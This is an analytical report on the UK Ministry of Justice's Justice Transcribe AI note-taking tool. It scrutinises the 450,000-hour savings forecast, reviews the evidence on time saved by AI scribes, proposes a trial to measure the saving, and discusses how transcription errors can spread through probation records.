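HMPPS has some ways to refuse changes. All proposals for change must now go through what it calls a gateway management system, and a panel chaired by the chief probation officer monitors the service's stability. When the government moved prisoners' automatic release dates forward in 2024, HMPPS froze all other changes for a month. As officials described them to MPs, though, these controls are mainly meant to protect staff from too much change at once, rather than to check whether an AI tool writes accurate notes. In May 2026, too late for this rollout, the National Audit Office published a guide with questions that audit and risk committees can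 ask when an organisation plans, deploys or scales up AI. According to Digital Watch's *UK NAO guide sets AI oversight questions for public bodies*, one of them is whether the organisation is clear about why it is using AI at all.

Checking a fluent draft for errors is harder than recording a meeting, so the need for training is easy to underestimate. Officers should have practised on drafts in which someone has planted omissions, misattributions and fabrications. This probably matters most for newer staff, who have written fewer notes of their own and have less sense of what a good one contains. Training 12,000 people for one hour each would take 12,000 hours. That is small beside the savings HMPPS expects, but staff would have to find the time in an already overfull working week before they saw any of those savings. Officers already had a great deal of guidance to read, so another document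 would have been a poor way to teach this skill. The ministry's usage data do not show how much training staff received.

Support has to continue after the launch. Suppliers update speech and language models, and an update can introduce mistakes that officers have not learned to look for. Someone has to retest the tool after each update and tell staff what has changed.

### Courts, prisons and policing

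The Ministry of Justice is now extending the tool to other work, where the wording matters in different ways. The closest to ordinary supervision is the interview for a pre-sentence report. In the courts pilot, officers use the tool's draft notes as one of several sources for the report. The ministry says the pilot will assess efficiency, the quality and consistency of reports, and whether the tool contributes to better-informed sentencing. These are better tests than whether staff like the tool, though the effect on sentencing will be very hard to assess because nobody can observe the sentence a judge would have passed with a different report. The stakes are also higher than in supervision, because an officer who supervises someone for a year has many chances to notice that an old note is wrong, whereas an officer writing a pre-sentence report may meet the person only once, and a judge may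 act on the report soon afterwards.

Judges in the Immigration and Asylum Chamber, where people challenge decisions to refuse them asylum or permission to stay, have their own version. It transcribes oral decisions, evidence and arguments and turns them into case notes and hearing documents. Government publications call it Justice Transcribe or Judicial Transcribe. The courts service finished testing AI transcription in the chamber at the start of 2025. Sarah Sackman told an MP in a written answer, the Ministry of Justice's *Criminal Proceedings* (2026), that the work had shown "strong accuracy", but she gave no figure. The Justice AI Unit's *Justice Transcribe in Courts* lists early "signals" such as less manual note-taking and faster preparation of documents, also without numbers. In March 2026 Sackman confirmed, in the Ministry of Justice's *HM Courts and Tribunals Service* (2026), that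 the ministry had published no estimate of the time AI transcription would save across the courts. The ministry extended the tool to the whole chamber in June 2026, according to the UK government.

Sackman's January answer was to an MP who had asked how people would identify, challenge and correct errors in AI transcripts of criminal proceedings. Sackman said that any work to expand AI transcripts in the courts would establish "robust processes" for all three. The government did not describe any such processes when it announced the asylum rollout five months later.

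Justice Transcribe's most demanding test is in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes. In April 2026 the government announced a study of whether the tool could produce transcripts there to the required accuracy, faster and at lower cost. The Ministry of Justice's *AI court transcripts to boost access to justice for victims* explains that the government wants this because some victims have paid hundreds or even thousands of pounds to find out exactly what was said in their case. From spring 2027 victims will be able to get the judge's sentencing remarks free on request, so the ministry also has a financial reason to want cheaper transcripts.

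Good results in probation would not show that the tool can produce reliable court transcripts. A case note is an officer's account of a meeting in a few hundred words. It leaves out most of what was said, and with it most of the speech recogniser's mistakes. The officer, who was at the meeting, can correct any that remain and signs off the note as a fair account. A court transcript has to record the exact words spoken, so every mistake stays in it. Its readers may include a victim who could not face attending or a lawyer looking for grounds of appeal, and they have no memory of the hearing to check it against. An appeal can depend on exactly how a judge directed the jury, so a fair paraphrase is not enough.

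Even 99.5% accuracy, the standard for the companies that do this work now, would not be enough by itself, because an overall score hides the worst errors, as it does in probation. If the software turns a sentence of fifteen months into fifty, it gets only one word wrong. The Crown Court study therefore needs both an overall score and a separate check on the words that matter most, such as numbers, names, dates and negatives.

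Lawyers responded to the study with cautious approval. In the New Law Journal's *AI transcripts put to the test* (2026), Katie Wheatley, a partner at the law firm Bindmans, said she expected the research to explore how to verify accuracy and how the courts would protect recordings of closed hearings. Brett Dixon, vice president of the Law Society, which represents solicitors, wanted it to cover fairness, confidentiality and staff training, and asked the courts to keep the audio so people could check transcripts against it.

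The ministry is also exploring uses in prisons and policing, but has given few details. Prison officers have many of their important conversations on noisy landings, often in passing, and a tool designed for two people in an interview room might do badly there. In policing, how well the tool worked would depend on the task. A summary of a routine meeting is much like a case note, but a record of an interview with a suspect is closer to a court transcript, because a trial may depend on the exact words of a question and its answer.

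## How the 450,000 hours are calculated

Probation Workforce Transformation, a team inside HMPPS, used a model to estimate that Justice Transcribe could save probation staff 450,000 hours a year. The Ministry of Justice published the estimate on 8 June 2026, in two short paragraphs near the end of its second release of usage data. The ministry said the model relies on assumptions about how widely staff adopt the tool, how much time they save per meeting and how many meetings take place in a year, but did not give any of the values used.

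Outsiders can still roughly check the figure, because the ministry has published how many meetings staff summarise and the same HMPPS team has given a working assumption that each summary saves ten minutes. On those numbers, staff already use the tool at close to the rate the forecast requires. The 450,000 hours therefore depend almost entirely on the ten-minute assumption, and the ministry has published very little evidence on whether it is right.

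### The forecast and the NAO's figure

The forecast covers only sentence management staff. The ministry said wider uses could reduce workloads further, so the 450,000 hours presumably exclude savings on other work, such as pre-sentence reports. The ministry did not say which year the forecast describes. It is probably a typical year with the tool in full use, because the saving in the first year must have been well below 450,000 hours. Staff summarised 1.5 million meetings up to mid-September 2026, which comes to 250,000 hours at ten minutes each, and most regions did not have the tool for the first few months.

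The ministry calls the 450,000 hours an expected "workload reduction", which is not quite the same as time saved. HMPPS calculates workloads from assumed task times, so if it cut the assumed time for a supervision meeting by ten minutes, the calculated workload would fall that day, even for an officer who still spent just as long on notes. The ministry has not said whether HMPPS has made such a cut. If it has, a later drop in the workload figures would not confirm the forecast, because the drop would partly come from the same assumed saving.

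Only the June release, the second of the Ministry of Justice's three data releases, contains the forecast. The February release did not mention one. The introduction to the August release again said that the document included a separate forecast by the HMPPS team, but there is no forecast in it. Perhaps someone reused the June text and cut the forecast but not the sentence introducing it. The ministry gave no explanation. HMPPS may have been revising the number, or may have seen no need to repeat it.

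The 450,000-hour figure appeared again in October, when Scottish Legal News attributed it to a National Audit Office (NAO) case study without explaining who had done the calculation. The NAO's web summary of the study gives no hours figure. The NAO very probably repeated HMPPS's forecast, because a separate calculation, with its own assumptions about adoption, time and volume, would be unlikely to produce exactly the same round number. If so, there is only one estimate, which two public bodies have published.

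HMPPS forecast a saving for sentence management staff, but the October news report omits that detail and refers to "staff hours" in general. In its December overview of the ministry, the National Audit Office was more cautious and gave only the purpose of the rollout, which was to reduce the time staff spend writing up meetings.

### Working backwards from the answer

Whatever the details of the model, it has to come down to a multiplication:

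hours saved = meetings summarised × minutes saved per meeting / 60

If Justice Transcribe saves ten minutes a meeting, six meetings save an hour, so saving 450,000 hours a year requires 2.7 million meetings a year. This calculation is a reconstruction, because the ministry does not say that the model uses ten minutes. The ten-minute assumption and the forecast come from the same team and appear in the same release, but the ministry presents them separately.

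Other inputs would give the same total. As an illustration, if staff held 3.6 million meetings a year in which they could use the tool, they would save 450,000 hours by using it in three-quarters of them and saving ten minutes each time, in half and saving 15 minutes, or in all of them and saving seven and a half minutes.

If each summary saves 15 minutes, staff would need to summarise 1.8 million meetings a year, a rate they have already passed, but if it saves seven and a half minutes, they would need to summarise 3.6 million, which is far above the current rate. Anyone checking the forecast in a year's time will need to know which version HMPPS had in mind, and HMPPS could make that clear by publishing three numbers.

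### How many meetings staff summarise

The Ministry of Justice takes its meeting counts from the application's usage records and publishes them on its web page *Justice Transcribe*. The first three totals below come from the ministry's data releases, starting with the one published in February. The last comes from its web page on the progress of its AI projects. Each yearly rate is the number of meetings added since the previous count, divided by the number of days between the two counts and multiplied by 365.

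| Count up to | Total since 7 October 2025 | Added since previous count | Days | Yearly rate | Hours a year at ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February 2026 | over 150,000 | 150,000 | 128 | 0.4 million | 70,000 |
| 2 June 2026 | over 800,000 | 650,000 | 110 | 2.2 million | 360,000 |
| 29 July 2026 | over 1.2 million | 400,000 | 57 | 2.6 million | 430,000 |
| 14 September 2026 | over 1.5 million | 300,000 | 47 | 2.3 million | 390,000 |

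Use rose about fivefold when the tool went national and has stayed high since. The rates for the last three periods are all slightly below the 2.7 million that the reconstruction requires.

These rates are less precise than they look, because the ministry gives each total only as "over" some round number. If it rounds down to the nearest 100,000, the total on 29 July could have been anything from 1.2 million to just under 1.3 million. Subtracting one rounded total from another increases the uncertainty, particularly over a short period. The rate for June and July could be anywhere from 1.9 to 3.2 million, and the rate for August and early September anywhere from 1.6 to 3.1 million. The rate for February to June is more certain, at between 2.0 and 2.5 million (assuming the ministry rounded the February total down to the nearest 50,000), but some offices were still waiting for the tool then.

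So the apparent fall over the summer, from 2.6 to 2.3 million, may not be real. The last period also included a bank holiday and slightly more than its share of weekends. Per working day, the fall is only from about 9,800 meetings to 9,400. People taking leave in August could easily explain that difference.

Combining the two summer periods gives a better estimate, because the same rounding error matters less over 104 days. Staff summarised about 700,000 meetings between 2 June and 14 September, a rate of roughly 2.5 million a year. At ten minutes each, that is about 410,000 hours. Because of rounding, the rate could be anywhere from 2.1 million to 2.8 million, or 350,000 to 470,000 hours. If it is 2.5 million, staff would have to use the tool about 10% more to reach the 2.7 million meetings a year needed for 450,000 hours.

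The comparison probably makes the forecast look slightly better than it should. The forecast covers only sentence management staff, but the ministry counts meetings by all probation staff. If a tenth of the meetings were for other work, the rate for sentence management would be nearer 2.2 million. The ministry has not published a breakdown.

The ministry also has not published the total number of probation meetings, which would show how much more the tool could be used. A crude check is to assume one meeting a month with each of the roughly 167,000 people HMPPS was supervising in the community in March 2025, which would make 2 million a year. The reconstruction requires 2.7 million, or about 16 a year for each person, and staff are already summarising about 15. Some of these will be meetings with people in prison, and the ministry says staff also use the tool for "case interactions" outside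 supervision sessions. Even so, the figure suggests that many officers already use the tool, and it may also mean that there are few meetings left in which they could start using it.

The number of meetings can also fall, as it did for some people under the Reset and Impact schemes. Justice Transcribe saves no time on a meeting that isn't held, so if HMPPS counts the hours freed by cancelling a meeting, it can't also count the ten minutes it would have saved by summarising it. A careful calculation would reduce the annual number of meetings to allow for this, and increase it for the extra people that sentencing reforms will bring into supervision. The ministry has not said whether it made either adjustment.

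In its August release, the Ministry of Justice counts meetings transcribed and meetings summarised separately. Both counts are over 1.2 million, and the ministry multiplies each by ten minutes to get an indicative 200,000 hours. The summaries come from the transcripts, so the two counts must cover largely the same meetings, and adding the two figures together would count the saving twice.

### The ten minutes

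The HMPPS team describes the ten minutes as a "broad operational assumption" and says that using the tool "may save" about that much. All three data releases use the same figure and wording, although the number of summarised meetings grew eightfold and the tool reached every region between the first and the third. HMPPS may have rechecked the assumption and found the same answer, but the ministry has not mentioned doing so.

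The ministry warns that its calculation ignores differences in the length and type of meeting, in how people use the tool and in the quality of the summaries. These differences alone would not make the total wrong. If staff saved five minutes on half of all meetings and 15 on the other half, the average would still be ten. But nobody outside HMPPS knows whether the average is ten, and there are reasons to expect it to change.

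People tend to use a new tool first where it helps them most. An officer might start by recording long, complicated meetings that used to take half an hour to write up, and only later record quick check-ins that needed three lines. The number of recorded meetings would then rise while the average saving fell, so multiplying the new number by the old average of ten minutes would exaggerate the total. The average saving could also rise if officers get faster at correcting drafts with practice, in which case the same calculation would understate the total.

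Careful checking also reduces the time saved, and correcting a bad enough summary could take longer than writing the note from scratch. The ministry's calculation still counts ten minutes saved for a meeting where that happens, or where the officer gives up on the draft.

The pilots provide the published evidence closest to a measurement. Besides the 75% reduction given on its web page, the Ministry of Justice has claimed that AI could cut note-taking time by 50%, according to Civil Service World's *'AI for all': MoJ launches AI action plan for civil servants*. The ministry has not explained the difference, and neither percentage can be converted into minutes without knowing how long a note originally took. Saving ten minutes would halve the time for a 20-minute note, or cut it by three-quarters for a note that took a little over 13 minutes. Both are believable times for writing up a supervision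 meeting, so the pilots are at least compatible with the ten-minute assumption.

Another rough check uses the account of the officer who used to spend the morning after a ten-appointment day catching up on notes. If the morning was four hours long and all ten notes were left to write, each took 24 minutes. Halving that would save 12 minutes per note and cutting it by three-quarters would save 18, so a saving of ten minutes looks cautious on this one account.

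Ten minutes is therefore a reasonable guess, but the total depends heavily on it. At 2.7 million meetings a year, each minute of average saving adds 45,000 hours. The table below shows how the total changes with the saving and the number of meetings. The top row uses the lowest rate that the summer's rounded figures allow, the middle row the best estimate of current use, and the bottom row the rate in the reconstruction.

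| Meetings a year | 5 minutes saved | 10 minutes saved | 15 minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 million | 175,000 hours | 350,000 hours | 525,000 hours |
| 2.5 million | 208,000 hours | 417,000 hours | 625,000 hours |
| 2.7 million | 225,000 hours | 450,000 hours | 675,000 hours |

Uncertainty about the number of meetings could change the total by perhaps 60,000 hours in either direction, while an error of five minutes in the time saved per meeting would change it by more than 200,000. At the current rate of use, the tool would have to save an average of about 11 minutes a meeting to reach 450,000 hours. Both 11 minutes and six are well within the range of what it might save. Weekly meeting counts from the ministry would not narrow this range much. Timing a few hundred officers as they write their notes, with and without the tool, would narrow it far more.

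Even if the tool saves only five minutes a meeting, it would save over 200,000 hours a year at its current rate of use, which is a lot for a service this short of staff. Which column is correct might matter little to a manager deciding whether to keep the tool, but it matters much more to someone planning how many people the service will need.

### How "may save" became "saved"

In its data releases, the ministry labelled the hours illustrative, listed what the calculation left out and kept the forecast separate from the usage figures. Most of these qualifications were missing from speeches and publicity.

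In February the Ministry of Justice multiplied 150,000 meetings by ten minutes to get 25,000 hours, and added an "Important" note that this was only an illustrative estimate. *Building a faster, fairer, and more accessible system with AI*, the home page of the ministry's Justice AI Unit, quotes Lammy describing trials of the tool as "saving 25,000 hours of time". This leaves out the original "may" and the assumption behind the figure, so a reader would naturally suppose that the trials had measured the saving. Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week* repeated the quotation in June, again without the caveat.

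On 9 June, the day after the ministry published the annual forecast, the government announced in the press release *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims* that the tool could free up the equivalent of 18,750 "calendar days" every year. It did not explain the figure, but 18,750 days of 24 hours make exactly 450,000 hours. In working days of seven and a half hours, the forecast comes to 60,000 days. The announcement kept the word "could", but its use of calendar days made the forecast look smaller, presumably by accident. Anyone who read the 18,750 as working days would think the forecast was about 140,000 hours, less than a third of the actual figure.

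In the same press release, though, Lammy spoke of "thousands of days of admin work saved for our probation staff", as if the saving had already happened. The ministry's illustrative total at the time was 133,333 hours, or nearly 18,000 working days, which is consistent with "thousands" but was calculated rather than measured. The headline of Civil Service World's *Lammy* (2026) that day stated without qualification that the AI rollout "will save" thousands of days of staff time. Computer Weekly kept the "could" for the 18,750 days but did not mention the assumptions behind them.

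The reported hours kept rising over the summer. Solicitor News' *Justice transcribes data records over 1 million probation meetings, summarised* reports that the ministry told Parliament that 800,000 meetings represented around 130,000 hours saved, based on an estimate of ten minutes each. That is a fair description, although "saved" is firmer than "may save". Solicitor News also reports a separate ministry statement that staff had used the tool more than a million times and that it "has saved more than 160,000 hours". A million meetings at ten minutes each is about 167,000 hours, so the ministry almost certainly did the same calculation but left out the assumption.

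The estimated saving rose from 25,000 to 133,333 to 200,000 hours between February and August only because the number of meetings grew, so the increase does not strengthen the case for the tool. If the true saving is four minutes per meeting, all three figures are too high by the same proportion, and counting more meetings would not reveal the error.

By September the ministry was calling the tool's impact "measurable" on its AI progress page, where the only numbers it gave were the 12,000 officers who had the tool and the 1.5 million meetings they had summarised. They show that a very large number of staff keep choosing to use the tool, which they would be unlikely to do if it regularly wasted their time. The UK government claims "early evidence of reduced administrative workload" in its digital roadmap, but it is referring to four new probation services together and gives no figure for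 any of them.

Unlike some other coverage, Solicitor News reported that the time savings came from an operational assumption and that actual savings could vary. But people often remember little beyond a headline and a number. A manager in another public body who had seen only those could reasonably believe that someone had timed probation officers at work and measured a saving of 450,000 hours. It would be accurate, and almost as short, to say that HMPPS forecasts that the tool could save sentence management staff about 450,000 hours a year.

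## Measuring time saved instead of assuming it

The time saved on a note is the difference between how long an officer spends on it with the tool and how long the same officer would have spent without it. Nobody can observe both for the same meeting, so one has to be estimated, and a loose estimate can be very inaccurate. *Frontline services*, a government web page about AI projects, puts the possible saving from AI note-taking in probation at up to 240,000 days a year. At seven and a half hours per working day, that is 1.8 million hours, four times HMPPS's forecast for sentence management staff.

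### Asking staff

The cheapest method is to ask users how much time they save. A survey can reach thousands of people and cover work that computers don't record. But users have to remember how long the job took before, and those who are glad to have stopped typing may forget the time they spend correcting the tool's output. People who like a tool are also more likely to fill in a survey about it.

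The ministry built Justice Transcribe from the code of another tool, Minute, according to *Frontline services*. i.AI reports in *Transcribing and auto-generating meeting summaries* that, in early user testing in central government, Minute cut the time needed to write up a 60-minute meeting by an hour. i.AI gave that figure before publishing the full analysis. Formal minutes also take much more work than a case note, so the figure is of little use for estimating the time saved in probation.

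Several departments have evaluated Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. The largest trial covered 20,000 civil servants, who reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, but it had no formal comparison group. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, ran a more careful trial, allocating 3,000 licences at random and adjusting the answers for uneven use and for who chose to reply. According to Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*, the estimated saving was about 60 minutes a week, less than half the weekly total in the larger trial. The staff and their jobs differed between the two trials, so the adjustments may not explain the whole gap.

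For *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), the Department for Work and Pensions surveyed 1,716 users and 2,535 colleagues without a licence. After allowing for differences in grade, job and enthusiasm for AI, it estimated an average saving of 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. Its estimate for searching for information alone was 26 minutes, so the 19 minutes looks like an average per task, not a total. The department acknowledged that staff had volunteered or been nominated by colleagues, that it had no measurements from before the trial, and that all the times were the staff's own estimates. Some users also said that checking the output had cancelled out the time saved.

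The Department for Business and Trade gave Copilot to 1,000 staff for three months in late 2024. About 70% were volunteers, and the department picked the rest at random. Its evaluators used diaries, interviews, observed exercises and usage data, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK*. Diaries help with the memory problem because people record how long a task took soon after finishing it. The evaluators found small time savings on most tasks, with the largest on written work, but scheduling and making images took longer with Copilot. They "did not find evidence that time savings have led to improved productivity", Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) reported. However, the trial had no group without Copilot, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement.

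All of these were office staff using a general assistant for emails, documents and meetings. Probation officers use Justice Transcribe repeatedly for one job, so the saving should be larger and easier to measure.

Social work is a closer match, since social workers also write narrative records on which someone's safety may depend. Kingston Council in London found that a tool called Magic Notes cut note-taking in supervisions by around 75%, according to the Local Government Association's *Kingston Council*. In social care, "supervision" usually means a manager's regular meeting with a social worker, so it may have little in common with a probation meeting beyond the name. The council also expected to cut the cost of time spent writing assessments and case notes by up to 50%. These are the council's own figures, which it used to make the financial case for the tool.

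### Timing the work

Timing staff as they work avoids relying on their memory. For *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, Rafi and colleagues, 2026), observers timed nine clinicians at Singapore General Hospital in two clinic sessions each, one with an AI scribe (the usual name in medicine for a tool that drafts notes from a recorded conversation) and one without. The hospital had built the scribe itself. The observers counted all the time each clinician spent at the computer, including waiting for the draft, reading it, editing it and copying it by hand into the patient's record. Over 169 consultations, the average fell from 5.3 minutes to 4.5, or 15%.

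The total time per patient went from 13.7 minutes to 13.2, a difference small enough to be chance. The clinicians spent 77% of the consultation looking at the patient, up from 70%, so the tool seems to have improved the appointment without shortening it. The same could happen in probation. An officer would type less during a meeting, but the meeting would still take half an hour, leaving no extra time for other work.

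Observation is expensive, so the study included only nine clinicians, and people may work differently when someone is watching. All nine had used the scribe for at least 30 notes in the previous three months, which excludes the slow first weeks of learning the tool but also excludes anyone who tried it and gave up. Even among these regular users, two spent at least as long on documentation with the scribe as without it. The clinicians also chose which session to do with it.

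System logs are much cheaper and can cover every note. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, a study of 10,336 emergency visits, found that doctors spent 72.6 fewer seconds (about 28% less time) on documentation during their shift when they used a scribe. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but doctors may still have reserved the scribe for patients whose notes were easy to write.

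Logs can also give a misleading measure of time. Tan and colleagues point out that they often record how long a note was open on the screen, even if the clinician was doing something else. They also leave out work done elsewhere, such as notes on paper. For Justice Transcribe, a log of edits would show how much officers changed in each draft, but not whether an officer who changed nothing had read it. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026) had editing data from 1,295 clinicians but still relied on a survey of 177 of them for the change in documentation time.

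### Finding a fair comparison

The obvious comparison is between the same staff before and after they get the tool. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening*, a review of early research, includes a study of 3,442 doctors that shows what can go wrong. Those who used an AI scribe went from 5.3 minutes per note to 4.8, which looks like a saving of half a minute. But doctors in the same organisation who did not use it went from 5.0 to 4.7. Something else was making everyone faster, and the saving that could be due to the scribe was much smaller:

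(5.3 − 4.8) − (5.0 − 4.7) = 0.2 minutes, or 12 seconds

This calculation is called difference-in-differences. Rotenstein and colleagues applied it to 8,581 clinicians at five American institutions, of whom 1,809 had adopted AI scribes. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* gives their result as 16 fewer minutes of documentation for every eight hours of scheduled appointments, or one minute per appointment if each lasted half an hour. The reduction was three times as large for clinicians who used a scribe in more than half their visits, but only 32% did so, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*. The other clinicians would not necessarily save as much if they used a scribe that often, because people who get the most out of a tool tend to use it most.

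Random assignment deals with that problem because it should spread keen and reluctant users evenly between the groups. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which researchers randomly assigned 238 doctors to use Nabla, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or no AI scribe. After two months, Nabla had cut the time spent writing notes by 9.5% compared with the doctors who had no scribe, though the true figure could plausibly be between 2% and 17%. The estimated cut for DAX was 1.7%, too small to distinguish from no effect.

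The trade magazine 24x7 reports that the average time doctors with Nabla spent on a note fell from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds, a drop of 15%. The difference from the comparison group was only 9.5%, so doctors without a scribe must have got quicker too, and a before-and-after study would have credited Nabla with the whole 15%. The 9.5% comes to about 26 seconds a note averaged over all visits, but doctors used Nabla in only 29.5% of them. If the whole saving came from those visits, it was nearly a minute and a half per note, or about 32%.

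DAX users reported less burnout and a lighter workload than the comparison group, and their workload scores improved slightly more than those of Nabla users. So doctors can feel better off with a tool that saves them no measurable time. Justice Transcribe's 4.7-star rating could likewise reflect real satisfaction but be weak evidence of how much time the tool saves.

An organisation that plans to give everyone the tool can randomise the order in which they get it and use those still waiting as the comparison group. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, describe such a trial at the University of Wisconsin, where 66 doctors and other practitioners got the tool in three waves. Time spent on notes fell by 0.34 hours, about 20 minutes, per eight-hour day. Participants typically saw 50 patients a week, so the saving was about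 two minutes per patient, assuming five full days' work. They used the tool for roughly 71% of notes, which makes the saving about three minutes per use.

The researchers also found that converting the trial's logs to a standard working day had created some false extreme values. When they removed the top 3% of observations for work outside normal hours, the apparent saving in that work was no longer statistically significant. The saving on notes remained significant after a similar check. Everyone in the trial had been willing to use the tool, so the result may overstate the saving for a workforce that includes sceptics.

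### From medical notes to case notes

None of these doctors could have saved ten minutes on a note, because their notes took only about five minutes before they used the tool. The percentage saved is a better guide for probation. Reductions per use of the tool range from 15% in Singapore to 28% in the emergency department and perhaps 32% with Nabla. They would save between three and six and a half minutes on a probation note that used to take 20 minutes. Even a 32% reduction would save ten minutes only if the note used to take at least 31 minutes.

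The ministry's pilot figure of 75% can also be compared with the time saved by human scribes. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites a programme in two American emergency departments in which scribes cut doctors' documentation time by 36%. The pilot figure would imply that software that leaves the checking to the user regularly does twice as well as a trained person, which would be surprising. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* reports that an AI scribe cut documentation time by 69%, but this was in simulated consultations, where clinicians had no clinic to keep on schedule and no real patient depended on the note.

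Still, there are good reasons to expect a larger saving in probation. Doctors had already found ways to write quickly. In Wisconsin, 85% used templates before the trial and 59% used a speech program. An officer who writes a narrative account from memory has more typing that the tool could save. The medical studies also mostly date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models probably write drafts that need less correction, although a person reads them no faster. From this evidence, I would estimate a saving somewhat below ten minutes, but the settings differ too much to be sure.

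### What is left after checking

The figure HMPPS needs is the net saving on each meeting:

net minutes saved = writing avoided − (starting the recording + explaining it + reading the draft + correcting it)

The numbers in this table are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Minutes | Ordinary meeting | Short check-in | Meeting with a poor draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing avoided | 16 | 5 | 16 |
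| Starting the recording | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Explaining it | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Reading the draft | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Correcting it | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Net saving | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The short check-in saves no time because the fixed overhead cancels out the officer's gain, and the poor draft saves none because the officer has to repair it. If half of all meetings were ordinary and saved ten minutes each, 40% were short check-ins and 10% produced poor drafts, the average saving would be five minutes, even though an officer asked about a typical meeting could truthfully answer ten.

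The time saved depends on how much the officer reads. The figures for an ordinary meeting allow two minutes for reading, which is enough to read a 300-word draft carefully but not to compare it with the transcript. A 5,000-word transcript takes about 21 minutes to read at 240 words a minute, so an officer who read all of it would take 11 minutes longer than without the tool. The tool therefore saves time only if officers check selectively, and any study that times them has to record how much they checked.

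### What the national rollout removed

HMPPS was already introducing Justice Transcribe region by region in late 2025, so it could have chosen at random which areas went next. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* explains that the Wisconsin team also chose a staggered design because starting everyone at once was impractical. HMPPS had plenty of areas to randomise, since the Probation Service has 108 local Probation Delivery Units. Spreading the rollout over six months would have delayed the benefit for some units, but it would have let HMPPS measure the time saved.

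The national rollout in February and March 2026 ended that chance. A simple comparison of 2025 with 2026 would also include the effects of the other digital services launched in April.

Analysts may be able to learn something from the four months before the national rollout, when some regions had the tool and others did not. If nDelius keeps the time at which officers saved each note, analysts could compare how the delay between meeting and note changed in the two groups of regions, and how many notes officers finished in the evening. This would take little work and be worth doing. It would not show how many minutes the tool saved, because a note saved the next morning could have taken five minutes to write or forty. There is also no sign that HMPPS chose the early regions at random, so differences between the groups may have other causes.

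The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) is trying to avoid this problem with Local Transcribe, a version of Minute it is developing for councils. Before the trial, the team plans to establish how the work goes without the tool, so that it can "measure genuine impact from day one" (MHCLG Digital, *Building Local Transcribe for local government*, 2026). If the trial includes social workers' case notes, it could give probation its best outside comparison.

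### A test of the ten minutes

HMPPS can still create a comparison group by asking some officers to work without the tool for a few weeks. A workable trial could include 300 sentence management staff, of both grades, from 24 delivery units, two in each region. One unit in each region should be under heavy pressure, because officers there may have the least time to check a draft. The National Audit Office found that an average of 46 units a month in 2024-25 were too stretched to deliver all the supervision work required of them.

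The study would last ten weeks. Each officer would use the tool for five of them, chosen at random, and work without it for the other five, so that each person is compared with themselves. Everyone has had months to practise, so further learning would do little to distort the result. Whole weeks work better than single days because officers often write notes the morning after a meeting. Each note should count towards the week of the meeting, even if the officer wrote it later.

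The main outcome would be all the staff time a note takes, from setting up and explaining the recording to writing, reading, correcting and saving the note. Officers could press a button to start and stop a timer, and observers could sit beside a few dozen of them to check the times. That check matters because officers who want to keep the tool have a reason to be slow without it, and some will be out of practice at writing notes themselves. Summaries that officers throw away must count too, because the ministry's ten-minute calculation includes them. Reviewers who do not know how each note was written should compare the notes, so that a quick note with too little detail is not counted as a saving.

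Staff use the tool about four times a week on average, so five weeks each way would give some 20 meetings with it and 20 without per officer. Suppose the time for a note varies from meeting to meeting with a standard deviation of 12 minutes, and the average saving varies between officers with a standard deviation of six. (Both numbers are guesses, which a short pilot could replace.) The margin of error on the overall saving would then be:

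1.96 × √(6²/300 + 2 × 12²/6,000) ≈ 0.8 minutes

That is precise enough to tell ten minutes from eight, and easily enough to tell it from five.

Withholding the tool from some officers would lose the service relatively little time, which weakens the objection that an overstretched service should not take a popular tool away from anyone. If the tool saves ten minutes a meeting, 300 officers going without it for 20 meetings each would lose 1,000 hours in total. The whole service would save more than that in a single working day under HMPPS's forecast.

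HMPPS should publish in advance what it would conclude from each result. An average saving of nine minutes or more would support the ten-minute assumption, given the margin of error. An average below seven and a half minutes would mean rejecting the forecast, because staff would have to use the tool far more than they do now to reach 450,000 hours. For anything in between, HMPPS should recalculate the forecast using the measured average instead of ten minutes. It should also publish separate results for short and long meetings, because if the tool saves no time on a five-minute check-in, officers would do better to type those notes themselves.

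## Finding and correcting errors in AI-written notes

An error in a case note does no harm until someone acts on it. In a hypothetical case, a man who must stay away from his former partner's flat tells his probation officer that he did not go there. The speech recogniser drops the "not", so the draft summary states that he went to the flat and that his brother collected his post. The officer, who saw nine other people that day, skims the draft the next morning and approves it.

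Three weeks later the officer updates the man's risk assessment. The note indicates that he has broken a condition that protects his former partner, so the officer raises his risk of serious harm to high. The officer is a Probation Service Officer and can't take high-risk cases, so the case passes to a Probation Officer who has never met the man. When the new officer asks about the visit, the man denies it. Given what is on file, this looks like a lie, and the new officer records that he plays down his behaviour. A month later he misses an appointment. That alone might have led to a warning, but together with the visit and the apparent lie it could easily send him back to prison.

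The visit now appears in a case note, a risk assessment and the recall papers. A reader could mistake these for three pieces of evidence, though all three come from one missing word. Correcting the case note would leave the other two documents wrong. Such papers can affect a person for years. In the Probation Institute's *Probation Quarterly* (2026), Bradley Read explores how parole dossiers can shape a prisoner's identity and influence their rehabilitation.

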